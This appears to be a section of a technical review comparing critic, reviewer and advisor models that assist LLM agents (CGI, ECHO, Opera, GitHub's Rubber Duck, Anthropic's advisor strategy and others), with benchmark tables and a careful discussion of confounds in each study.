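Someone who can train a critic for an open actor could train the actor instead. Polezhaev and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-4B, rewarding it for correct answers to MuSiQue questions with supplied passages until it stopped improving. They then trained a new critic for the improved actor. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Actor | Critic | Supplied passages | Wikipedia |
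|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 21.56 | 10.38 |
| Original | Trained with the original actor | 46.88 | 21.13 |
| Trained | None | 49.69 | 19.69 |
| Trained | Trained with the original actor | 51.69 | 24.44 |
| Trained | Trained with the trained actor | 63.56 | 23.38 |

With supplied passages, training the actor worked slightly better than adding a critic to the original actor. Combining the two worked best, but only with a new critic trained on the improved actor. The original critic had added 25 points to the original actor's score but added only 2 to the improved actor's, while the new critic added 13.9. On Wikipedia, the original critic did as well as the new one, which had been trained only with supplied passages.

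These results differ from those of Xi and colleagues (2024), whose critic added almost nothing once they had trained the actor on revisions the critic had guided. The actor in the MuSiQue experiment had trained without a critic, so it could still benefit from one.

### Teaching the actor to use critiques

An actor can also train with the critic. *The Lighthouse of Language* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called Critique-Guided Improvement (CGI), using Llama-3-8B as both actor and critic. At each step, the actor proposes five actions. The critic assesses whether each one is possible, useful and efficient, grades it and suggests a revision. The actor then writes its final action.

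The critic learned by imitating about 32,000 GPT-4o critiques from successful runs. The table gives average scores out of 100 on WebShop (a shopping task), ScienceWorld (a text game with school-level science experiments) and TextCraft (where the agent crafts Minecraft items from recipes). DGAP is a model that scores actions without explaining the scores.

| Critic | Original 8B actor | 8B actor trained on expert runs |
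|---|---|---|
| None | 12.65 | 51.66 |
| DGAP | 23.64 | 56.08 |
| Untrained 8B (self-critique) | 10.19 | 34.13 |
| Prompted GPT-4o | 32.28 | 54.04 |
| Trained 8B | 61.44 | 62.21 |

GPT-4o scored 45.5 when it did these tasks itself, far more than the original actor, but it was a much less useful critic than the trained 8B model. When GPT-4o wrote the training critiques, however, its prompt included a correct path through each task and an instruction not to mention it. The trained critic had in effect learned from thousands of worked solutions for these three environments, while GPT-4o was tested as a critic without them. The trained critic's advantage is therefore better evidence about specialised training than about size.

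The largest gain, the original actor's rise from 14.5 to 68.5 on ScienceWorld with the trained critic, also needs checking. Yang and colleagues describe the 350 ScienceWorld tasks used for training as a sample from the benchmark's test set, but they don't say whether these overlap with the 200 tasks used for the scores. The description may only be loosely worded, but any overlap would inflate the result.

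The trained critic raised the original actor's score by 48.8 points, but raised the score of the actor trained on expert runs by only 10.6. Yang and colleagues conclude that training on expert runs made the actor worse at using critiques. The gain may also have been smaller because the actor and critic had learned much the same things from training on solutions to these tasks. Shared knowledge can't be the full explanation, though, because on ScienceWorld the trained actor scored 55.9 with the critic, 12.6 points less than the original actor did with the same critic.

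To fix this, they have the actor work with the critic, then train the actor on its successful runs, including examples of how it changed its actions after a critique. The average with the critic was 68.5 after one round and 74.2 after three. Leaving out the critique examples in the first round lowered the average to 50.4, below the untrained actor's 61.4. Training an actor on the task without critiques may therefore weaken its ability to follow them.

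The critic's share of the improvement depends on the starting point. Adding the critic to the original actor accounts for 48.8 points of the 61.5-point total gain, and training the actor accounts for the other 12.8. But three rounds of training on successful runs, without any critic, brought the actor to 58.2. Compared with that result, the critic and the practice with critiques added 16 points.

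### Critics that go stale

The critic in CGI stays the same while the actor changes. *No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a fixed critic gradually becomes less useful because the actor makes different mistakes as it improves. For example, advice on how to use a website's search box helps at first, but later the actor may fail because it overlooked one condition in the request.

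ECHO trains the actor and critic together. The actor attempts a task and gets a score. The critic reads the attempt and its score and writes eight critiques. The actor then restarts the task eight times, each time with a different critique. GRPO updates both models, rewarding the actor for its new scores and the critic for the improvement.

The table compares ECHO with two alternatives for a Qwen3-4B actor. Scores are out of 100. DeepSearch is a set of questions that require several searches.

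| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.12 | 0.32 | 4.50 | 20.25 |
| GRPO without a critic | 82.37 | 87.50 | 79.14 | 33.25 |
| ECHO with a frozen critic | 83.60 | 85.75 | 68.58 | 40.25 |
| ECHO | 90.03 | 91.25 | 82.88 | 47.25 |

(Qwen3-4B wins 0.3% of ALFWorld games here and 23.8% in the experiment by Polezhaev and colleagues, so solo scores in this game depend heavily on the set-up.)

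Most of the improvement comes from training the actor, and ECHO adds 7.3 points on average. With a frozen critic, the average is about a point lower than without a critic, mostly because of a large drop on ScienceWorld. A Qwen2.5-7B actor with a frozen critic scored about nine points lower than plain GRPO on ScienceWorld, but slightly higher on the other three tasks. A critic that kept learning did better than a frozen one in all eight comparisons.

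The experiment doesn't establish that the frozen critic went stale. The critic starts as the same model as the actor, so freezing it apparently means that it never learned to criticise. The training curves offer some support for staleness, since on WebShop the version with the frozen critic started well and slowed down later. A more direct test would train a critic, freeze it and then improve the actor. Polezhaev and colleagues did something close to this with MuSiQue, where the old critic's value fell from 25 points to 2 with supplied passages and from 10.8 points to 4.8 on Wikipedia.

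Li and colleagues also used a separate model to sort the critiques by how specific they were. On WebShop, the share that gave only general guidance fell from 62% early in training to 9% late, while the share that identified a precise error rose from 13% to 42%. By the same model's ratings, the actor resolved the problem named in the critique 75% of the time at first and 95% at the end. The trends on ScienceWorld were similar.

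The critic's reward gives extra weight to small improvements near a perfect score. If the actor's score goes from *s* to *s*′, the reward is

ln[(1.1 − *s*) / (1.1 − *s*′)].

Raising the score from 0.90 to 0.95 gives a reward of 0.29, while raising it from 0.10 to 0.15 gives only 0.05. However, GRPO compares critiques of the same attempt, which all share the starting score *s*, so that part of the formula cancels. The formula still spreads good results further apart, so the difference between final scores of 0.9 and 1.0 counts about 4.5 times as much as the difference between 0.4 and 0.5. Using the plain difference in scores instead lowered the 4B actor's result by 3.3 points on WebShop and 4.3 on ScienceWorld.

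The prompt for ECHO's critic includes the official score and the scoring rules, which few critics would have in practice. The critic must treat the score as correct and write "none" if the attempt earned full marks, so it has little chance to raise a false alarm about a perfect attempt. For every other attempt, the score shows how far it fell short.

This also affects the best evidence that the critiques help. Late in training on WebShop, a second attempt raised the average score by 7.5 points with a critique and by 0.2 without one. Most experiments with agents lack such a control. But the critique also carries information from the score, which the actor in the control didn't get. Showing the actor the score and the rules directly would separate the value of that information from the value of the critic's diagnosis.

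The benchmark results appear to measure the trained actor alone, so the score seems to be needed only during training. Training took 11% to 25% longer than with plain GRPO. An airline that wanted to keep using the critic after training would have to run it without the score, and Li and colleagues don't test how well it would then tell good attempts from bad ones.

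## Coding agents and commercial review tools

Builders of coding agents have mostly used a strong off-the-shelf model as the critic instead of training one. The most detailed study of this set-up is *Opera*, from September 2026. Its default critic is GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI, and its actors are Qwen3.5-9B, Muse Glimmer-30B, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. GPT-5.6 Sol is very probably stronger than all four, though *Opera* does not report its solo score.

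### One note at a time

The critic reviews the run every five turns, or every ten on the longest tasks. It also reviews immediately if the actor stalls, repeats itself, hits errors, claims to be done or submits its work. It reads the record of the run but can't execute anything itself. Most reviews end without a comment. When the critic does object, it must choose one of nine types of note, which cover five stages of the work:

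- **Search:** the actor hasn't found the relevant code, or is editing the wrong place.
- **Reading:** it keeps rereading code when the fix is already clear, or has misread an error message.
- **Editing:** its change violates a requirement, covers too much or too little, or has faulty logic.
- **Testing:** it lacks the evidence it needs for its next decision.
- **Submission:** it claims to be finished without enough evidence.

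Each note cites evidence, proposes one correction and sets a fixed criterion for when the problem counts as solved. A separate call to the critic model, called the audit, accepts or rejects the note before the actor sees it. Only one note can be open at a time, and closing it requires a second audit.

In one run, the actor had to recognise an email program's built-in mailboxes by their IDs. Its code compared each ID, such as "0", with mailbox names, such as INBOX, so it could never find a match. The critic pointed this out and told the actor to test the function with "0". The run succeeded, while three runs without the critic had failed.

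The table shows the percentage of tasks that Qwen3.8-27B solved, averaged over three runs. Terminal-Bench has command-line tasks, SWE-Bench Pro has repairs to real software projects, and DeepSWE has long engineering tasks.

| Critic | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-Bench Pro (100 tasks) | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9 | 75.3 | 32.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, without audits | 68.5 | 78.3 | 36.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with audits | 73.8 | 79.3 | 41.3 |

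Removing the audits eliminated two thirds of the gain on Terminal-Bench and half of it on DeepSWE. Even a frontier critic evidently raises many objections that it should have withheld, and the same model catches a good share of them when it reviews them a second time.

Weaker actors generally gained more. Qwen3.5-9B improved by 12.4 points on Terminal-Bench and 15.0 on SWE-Bench Pro, but solved no DeepSWE task with or without the critic. Muse Glimmer-30B gained 11.0 points on SWE-Bench Pro and nearly tripled its low score on DeepSWE. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained little on the two benchmarks where it was already strong and much more on DeepSWE.

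### Why stronger actors also lose more

*Opera* then analyzes only the runs in which the actor received a note. Here, the fix rate is how often these runs succeeded on tasks that the actor never solved without the critic, and the break rate is how often they failed on tasks that it always solved without the critic. Both rates were higher for stronger actors, while weaker actors rarely failed tasks they could already do.

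The proposed explanation is that stronger actors act on feedback more readily, so good and bad notes both affect them more. This fits the two strongest actors, which usually edited their code soon after a note and resolved most of the problems raised. It fits the other two less well. Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest model, edited after feedback about as often as Muse Glimmer-30B but resolved only about half of the notes it received on requirements and logic. Muse Glimmer-30B was slow to edit but eventually resolved most of the problems raised. Qwen3.5-9B therefore seems less limited by willingness to act on feedback than by skill. This would explain why it had few rescues, but not why it had few regressions, since a clumsy repair can also break working code.

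Task difficulty may explain the rest. Tasks that a 9-billion-parameter model solves every time are probably easy, so a critic has little to misread. A stronger actor also reliably solves harder tasks, where a plausible but wrong note can do more damage.

As in the pilot by Vasudev and colleagues, these rates come from comparing separate runs, so some of the changes are due to chance. The critic also sends notes mainly to runs that seem to be going badly, and some of those would have failed anyway. For both reasons, the regressions probably overstate the harm. Withholding a random half of the approved notes would give a much cleaner measure of their effect.

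Critics can still be a reasonable choice for strong actors, since the net gain on runs with notes was positive for all four. But under the break-even formula, a stronger actor has more successes to lose, and if it also follows bad advice more often, filtering the critic's objections matters more.

### Replacing the frontier critic

*Opera* also keeps the actor fixed and varies the critic, which is the actor's own model, a Claude model or GPT. All three critics did better than having no critic in 32 of 33 combinations. On DeepSWE, self-critique added 6.2 points for Qwen3.8-27B, about 70% of what GPT-5.6 Sol added. For Qwen3.5-9B, self-critique added at most 2.7 points, while GPT added at least 12.4 on the two benchmarks where that actor solved anything.

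So an equal critic was nearly good enough for a capable actor and almost useless for a weak one. Much of the effect came from the procedure around the critic, though. The software delivered only a third of the notes that self-critics proposed and withheld the rest, mostly because those notes raised new problems before the old one was closed. The comparison doesn't include a critic clearly weaker than its actor, or an arm in which the actor gets fixed reminders at the same points in the run.

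A stronger model can also supply training data, either by doing the tasks itself or by criticising the weaker model as it works. Training Qwen3.5-9B on successful runs by Qwen3.8-27B raised its score on unseen SWE-Bench Pro projects from 28.7% to 39.5%, but cut its Terminal-Bench score from 23.6% to 7.9%. Training it instead on its own successful runs, with Qwen3.8-27B as the critic, raised them to 38.9% and 25.8%. The stronger model was more useful as a critic in this comparison, although the runs with a critic supplied more than twice as many training examples from the same 67 tasks.

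### GitHub's second opinion

Vendors of commercial tools report much less. In April 2026, GitHub announced Rubber Duck, a reviewer for its command-line coding agent. When the user picks a Claude model as the actor, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 comments on the agent's plans and complex changes, and on its tests before they run. The agent can also ask for a review when it is stuck.

GitHub says that adding this reviewer to Claude Sonnet 4.6 closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet alone and Claude Opus 4.6 alone on SWE-Bench Pro. The announcement doesn't include either model's score, so the gain in points can't be calculated from it. A ten-point gap would mean a gain of about 7.5 points, and a four-point gap would mean about 3.

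GitHub says the reviewer helps more on difficult problems, and that the score was 3.8% higher on those spanning at least three files and 70 steps. If the gain on all problems was smaller, it was under 3.8 points. Since that gain was 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet and Opus, the gap was under about 5.1 points (3.8 / 0.747). This holds whether 3.8% means percentage points or a relative increase, because a relative increase of 3.8% is less than 3.8 points. A gain of two or three points is plausible and useful, but "74.7% of the gap" makes it sound much larger. If the gap is that small, solving a few more or fewer tasks would also change the percentage considerably.

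The reviewer's examples are more persuasive. In one, it found a loop that overwrote the same entry on each pass, which would have silently removed three of four categories from search results.

GitHub attributes the benefit to the reviewer being from a different model family, with different blind spots. But the published comparison changes the critic's family and strength together, and also gives Sonnet a second look at its work. Separating these effects would take at least three more arms: Sonnet reviewing itself, a smaller GPT model as the reviewer, and GPT-5.4 doing the tasks alone. If GPT-5.4 alone beats the pair, a customer could use it as the actor. GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent* confirms that the product always picks a contrasting model. In May, GitHub (2026) added a Claude reviewer for GPT sessions and upgraded the reviewer for Claude sessions to GPT-5.5.

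Google added a critic to its coding agent Jules in August 2025. The critic reads the finished patch in a single pass and flags problems without fixing them. Jules revises until the critic flags no more problems, so each false alarm forces another revision. Google did not name the critic model or publish any figures, so we cannot use Jules to judge how the capability gap affects revision.

### A cheap critic for seven coding agents

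Better evidence on critics that cost less than their actors comes from Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*. They used one critic, Qwen3.7-Plus, to review seven coding models. Per token of output, five of the actors cost 3 to 4.5 times as much as the critic, MiniMax-M2.5 costs about the same, and DeepSeek V4-Flash costs a quarter as much. (Price is only a rough guide to ability, and the study doesn't report how well the critic codes.)

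The critic starts fresh once the actor treats its work as finished. It can run its own tests on the work but can't change it, and it sends its findings back to the actor for repair. In one task, Qwen3.7-Max, as the actor, translated a COBOL program into Python, and the translation passed the actor's own checks. The critic tried a subtraction with a negative result and found that the Python version wrote a minus sign where the COBOL original wrote none. The actor reproduced the error and fixed it.

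Zhang and colleagues also tested eight ways of making the actor recheck its own work at the end. GitHub's comparison lacks this control. The table shows the average gains, in percentage points, for those eight versions and for four versions of the separate critic.

| Actor | Terminal-Bench, own recheck / critic | SWE-bench Verified, own recheck / critic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | +9.1 / +14.9 | −0.3 / +1.1 |
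| Qwen3.8-Max | +9.8 / +10.3 | +0.3 / +4.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0 / +4.5 | +4.2 / +2.0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +8.5 / +9.2 | +0.3 / +4.6 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | −0.3 / +3.0 | +6.2 / 0.0 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | −3.3 / +4.2 | −1.3 / +17.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | +2.1 / +7.9 | +8.9 / +9.2 |

The critic beat rechecking in twelve of the fourteen comparisons. Including the actor's repairs, it raised total cost by 13–25% on Terminal-Bench and by at most 4% on SWE-bench. The strictest kind of rechecking, which rejects the actor's first claim to have finished, raised total cost by 48–76%. The critic adds less because its cheaper tokens are used to look for problems, and the actor's tokens are used only for the repair.

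Individual rows are unreliable because each benchmark has only about 30 tasks, with three runs of each, which gives a typical critic entry a standard error of five or six points. Kimi alone accounts for nearly half of the average gain on SWE-bench. The researchers also chose the tasks partly based on how the actors scored without verification. If they reused those runs as the baseline, part of every gain could be regression to the mean, though this wouldn't favour the critic over rechecking.

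The results give little support to GitHub's emphasis on model families. The Qwen critic helped the two Qwen actors more than any others on Terminal-Bench, but helped them less than average on SWE-bench. Access to the software may matter more than family, because a failed test is evidence that the actor can check for itself. This test is more transparent than GitHub's but not fully independent, because several of the researchers work at Alibaba, which makes the critic. The study used only one critic model, so it can't show whether a stronger critic would have done better.

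### A cheap actor with a strong advisor

In the reverse arrangement, described in Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026), a cheaper model, Claude Sonnet or Haiku, does the work and can call Claude Opus for advice. Opus reads the whole conversation and returns a plan or correction, typically 400 to 700 tokens long. It doesn't use tools or write anything for the user. According to the product documentation, *Advisor tool*, the advisor must be at least as capable as the actor, and the software rejects any other pairing, such as Haiku advising Opus.

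Anthropic reports that Opus's advice raised Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Multilingual by 2.7 points and lowered the cost per task by 11.9%. According to a footnote, however, Sonnet working alone used extended thinking, while Sonnet with the advisor had thinking turned off and was given special instructions. Turning off thinking saves tokens, so the advisor may not be the reason for the lower cost. The comparison for Haiku is cleaner because thinking was off both times. Its score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, rose from 19.7% to 41.2% with advice. Haiku with advice still scored well below Sonnet alone but cost 85% less.

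*Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) tested the arrangement independently at ETH Zurich, with Gemini 3 Flash as the actor and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the advisor. It compared several ways of deciding when the actor should ask for advice. The table gives the success rate and cost per task, calculated from the published totals.

| Arrangement | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | τ²-bench |
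|---|---|---|---|
| Flash alone | 18.0%, $0.23 | 21.3%, $0.20 | 72.5%, $0.13 |
| Flash's system decides when to ask | 29.3%, $0.32 | 30.0%, $0.37 | 87.5%, $0.15 |
| Advice at random points | 28.0%, $0.35 | 30.7%, $0.45 | 85.8%, $0.21 |
| Rules based on Anthropic's advice | 41.3%, $0.43 | 34.7%, $0.55 | 83.3%, $0.18 |
| Learned timing | 48.0%, $0.44 | 34.7%, $0.50 | 93.3%, $0.19 |
| Pro alone | 62.0%, $0.92 | 51.3%, $1.22 | 98.3%, $0.56 |

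The learned timing comes from a small table that the researchers fitted to the outcomes of training runs. In the table, whether to consult the advisor depends on the stage of the run, any visible errors and whether the actor has already had advice. On SWE-bench, this method closed 68% of the gap between the two models. That share is slightly smaller than the one GitHub reports, but the gap here was 44 points, so the gain was 30 points.

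Letting the agent decide when to ask for help worked poorly on SWE-bench. The agent asked about 0.4 times per task, usually late in the run, whereas the learned rule triggered 2.8 requests per task. Anthropic's product also lets the actor decide, although Claude models may be better at judging when they need help.

The advisor also helped less because the actor sometimes ignored its advice. A model judge, which the researchers checked against human labels, classified 58% of the remaining SWE-bench failures under learned timing as mainly due to ignored advice. The two Gemini models also ran at different reasoning settings, low for the actor and high for the advisor, so the capability gap between them isn't due only to model size.

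*Good Judgment, Bad Advice* (2026) found that controllers advising a terminal agent raised its costs without improving its success. On easy tasks, most of which the agent could already do every time, the advice raised the cost by 29% and the pass rate by 7.1 points.

### The two arrangements on the same actors

*Steer, Don't Solve* compares a small trained critic with a strong prompted one. Both critics commented on the same frozen coding agents every five or ten steps and were told to give general guidance without writing code. The costs below include the actor and the critic.

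| Actor | Critic | SWE-bench Verified | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None | 8.8% | $0.05 |
| Qwen3-32B | Trained 8B | 13.8% | $0.04 |
| Qwen3-32B | Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.8% | $0.28 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | None | 20.0% | $0.08 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Trained 8B | 25.2% | $0.03 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.2% | $0.17 |

The small critic added about five points, and its cost was covered by savings from the actors needing fewer steps. Opus added about 18 points, at two to six times the original cost. For Qwen3-Next, each additional task solved with Opus cost roughly 50 cents. Neither actor is strong, so these results don't show what a small critic can do for a frontier model. Some of the small critic's benefit may come from a reminder, near the step limit, to submit the work.

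When Opus could suggest specific commands and code, Qwen3-32B's score rose from 26.8% to 40.6%. But in a sample of 50 tasks, more than 30% of the lines in 23 of the submitted patches came directly from Opus's comments, compared with one patch when Opus gave only general guidance. Much of the extra gain therefore probably came from copied solutions, which a critic weaker than its actor can't reliably supply.

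Which critic a user should choose depends mostly on which model is already the actor. A strong advisor suits a cheap actor when the job is largely routine but contains a few hard decisions. If the actor is expensive, a user can add a cheap critic that is able to test its work, which adds little cost, though the gain may also be small. A third option is to have the actor reason more. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) reports that on FrontierFinance, a set of financial research questions, a trained advisor raised an agent's score from 52.9% to 56.6% and its cost from $0.93 to $1.14 per question. The same agent scored 56.0% at $1.81 per question when run at high effort without an advisor.
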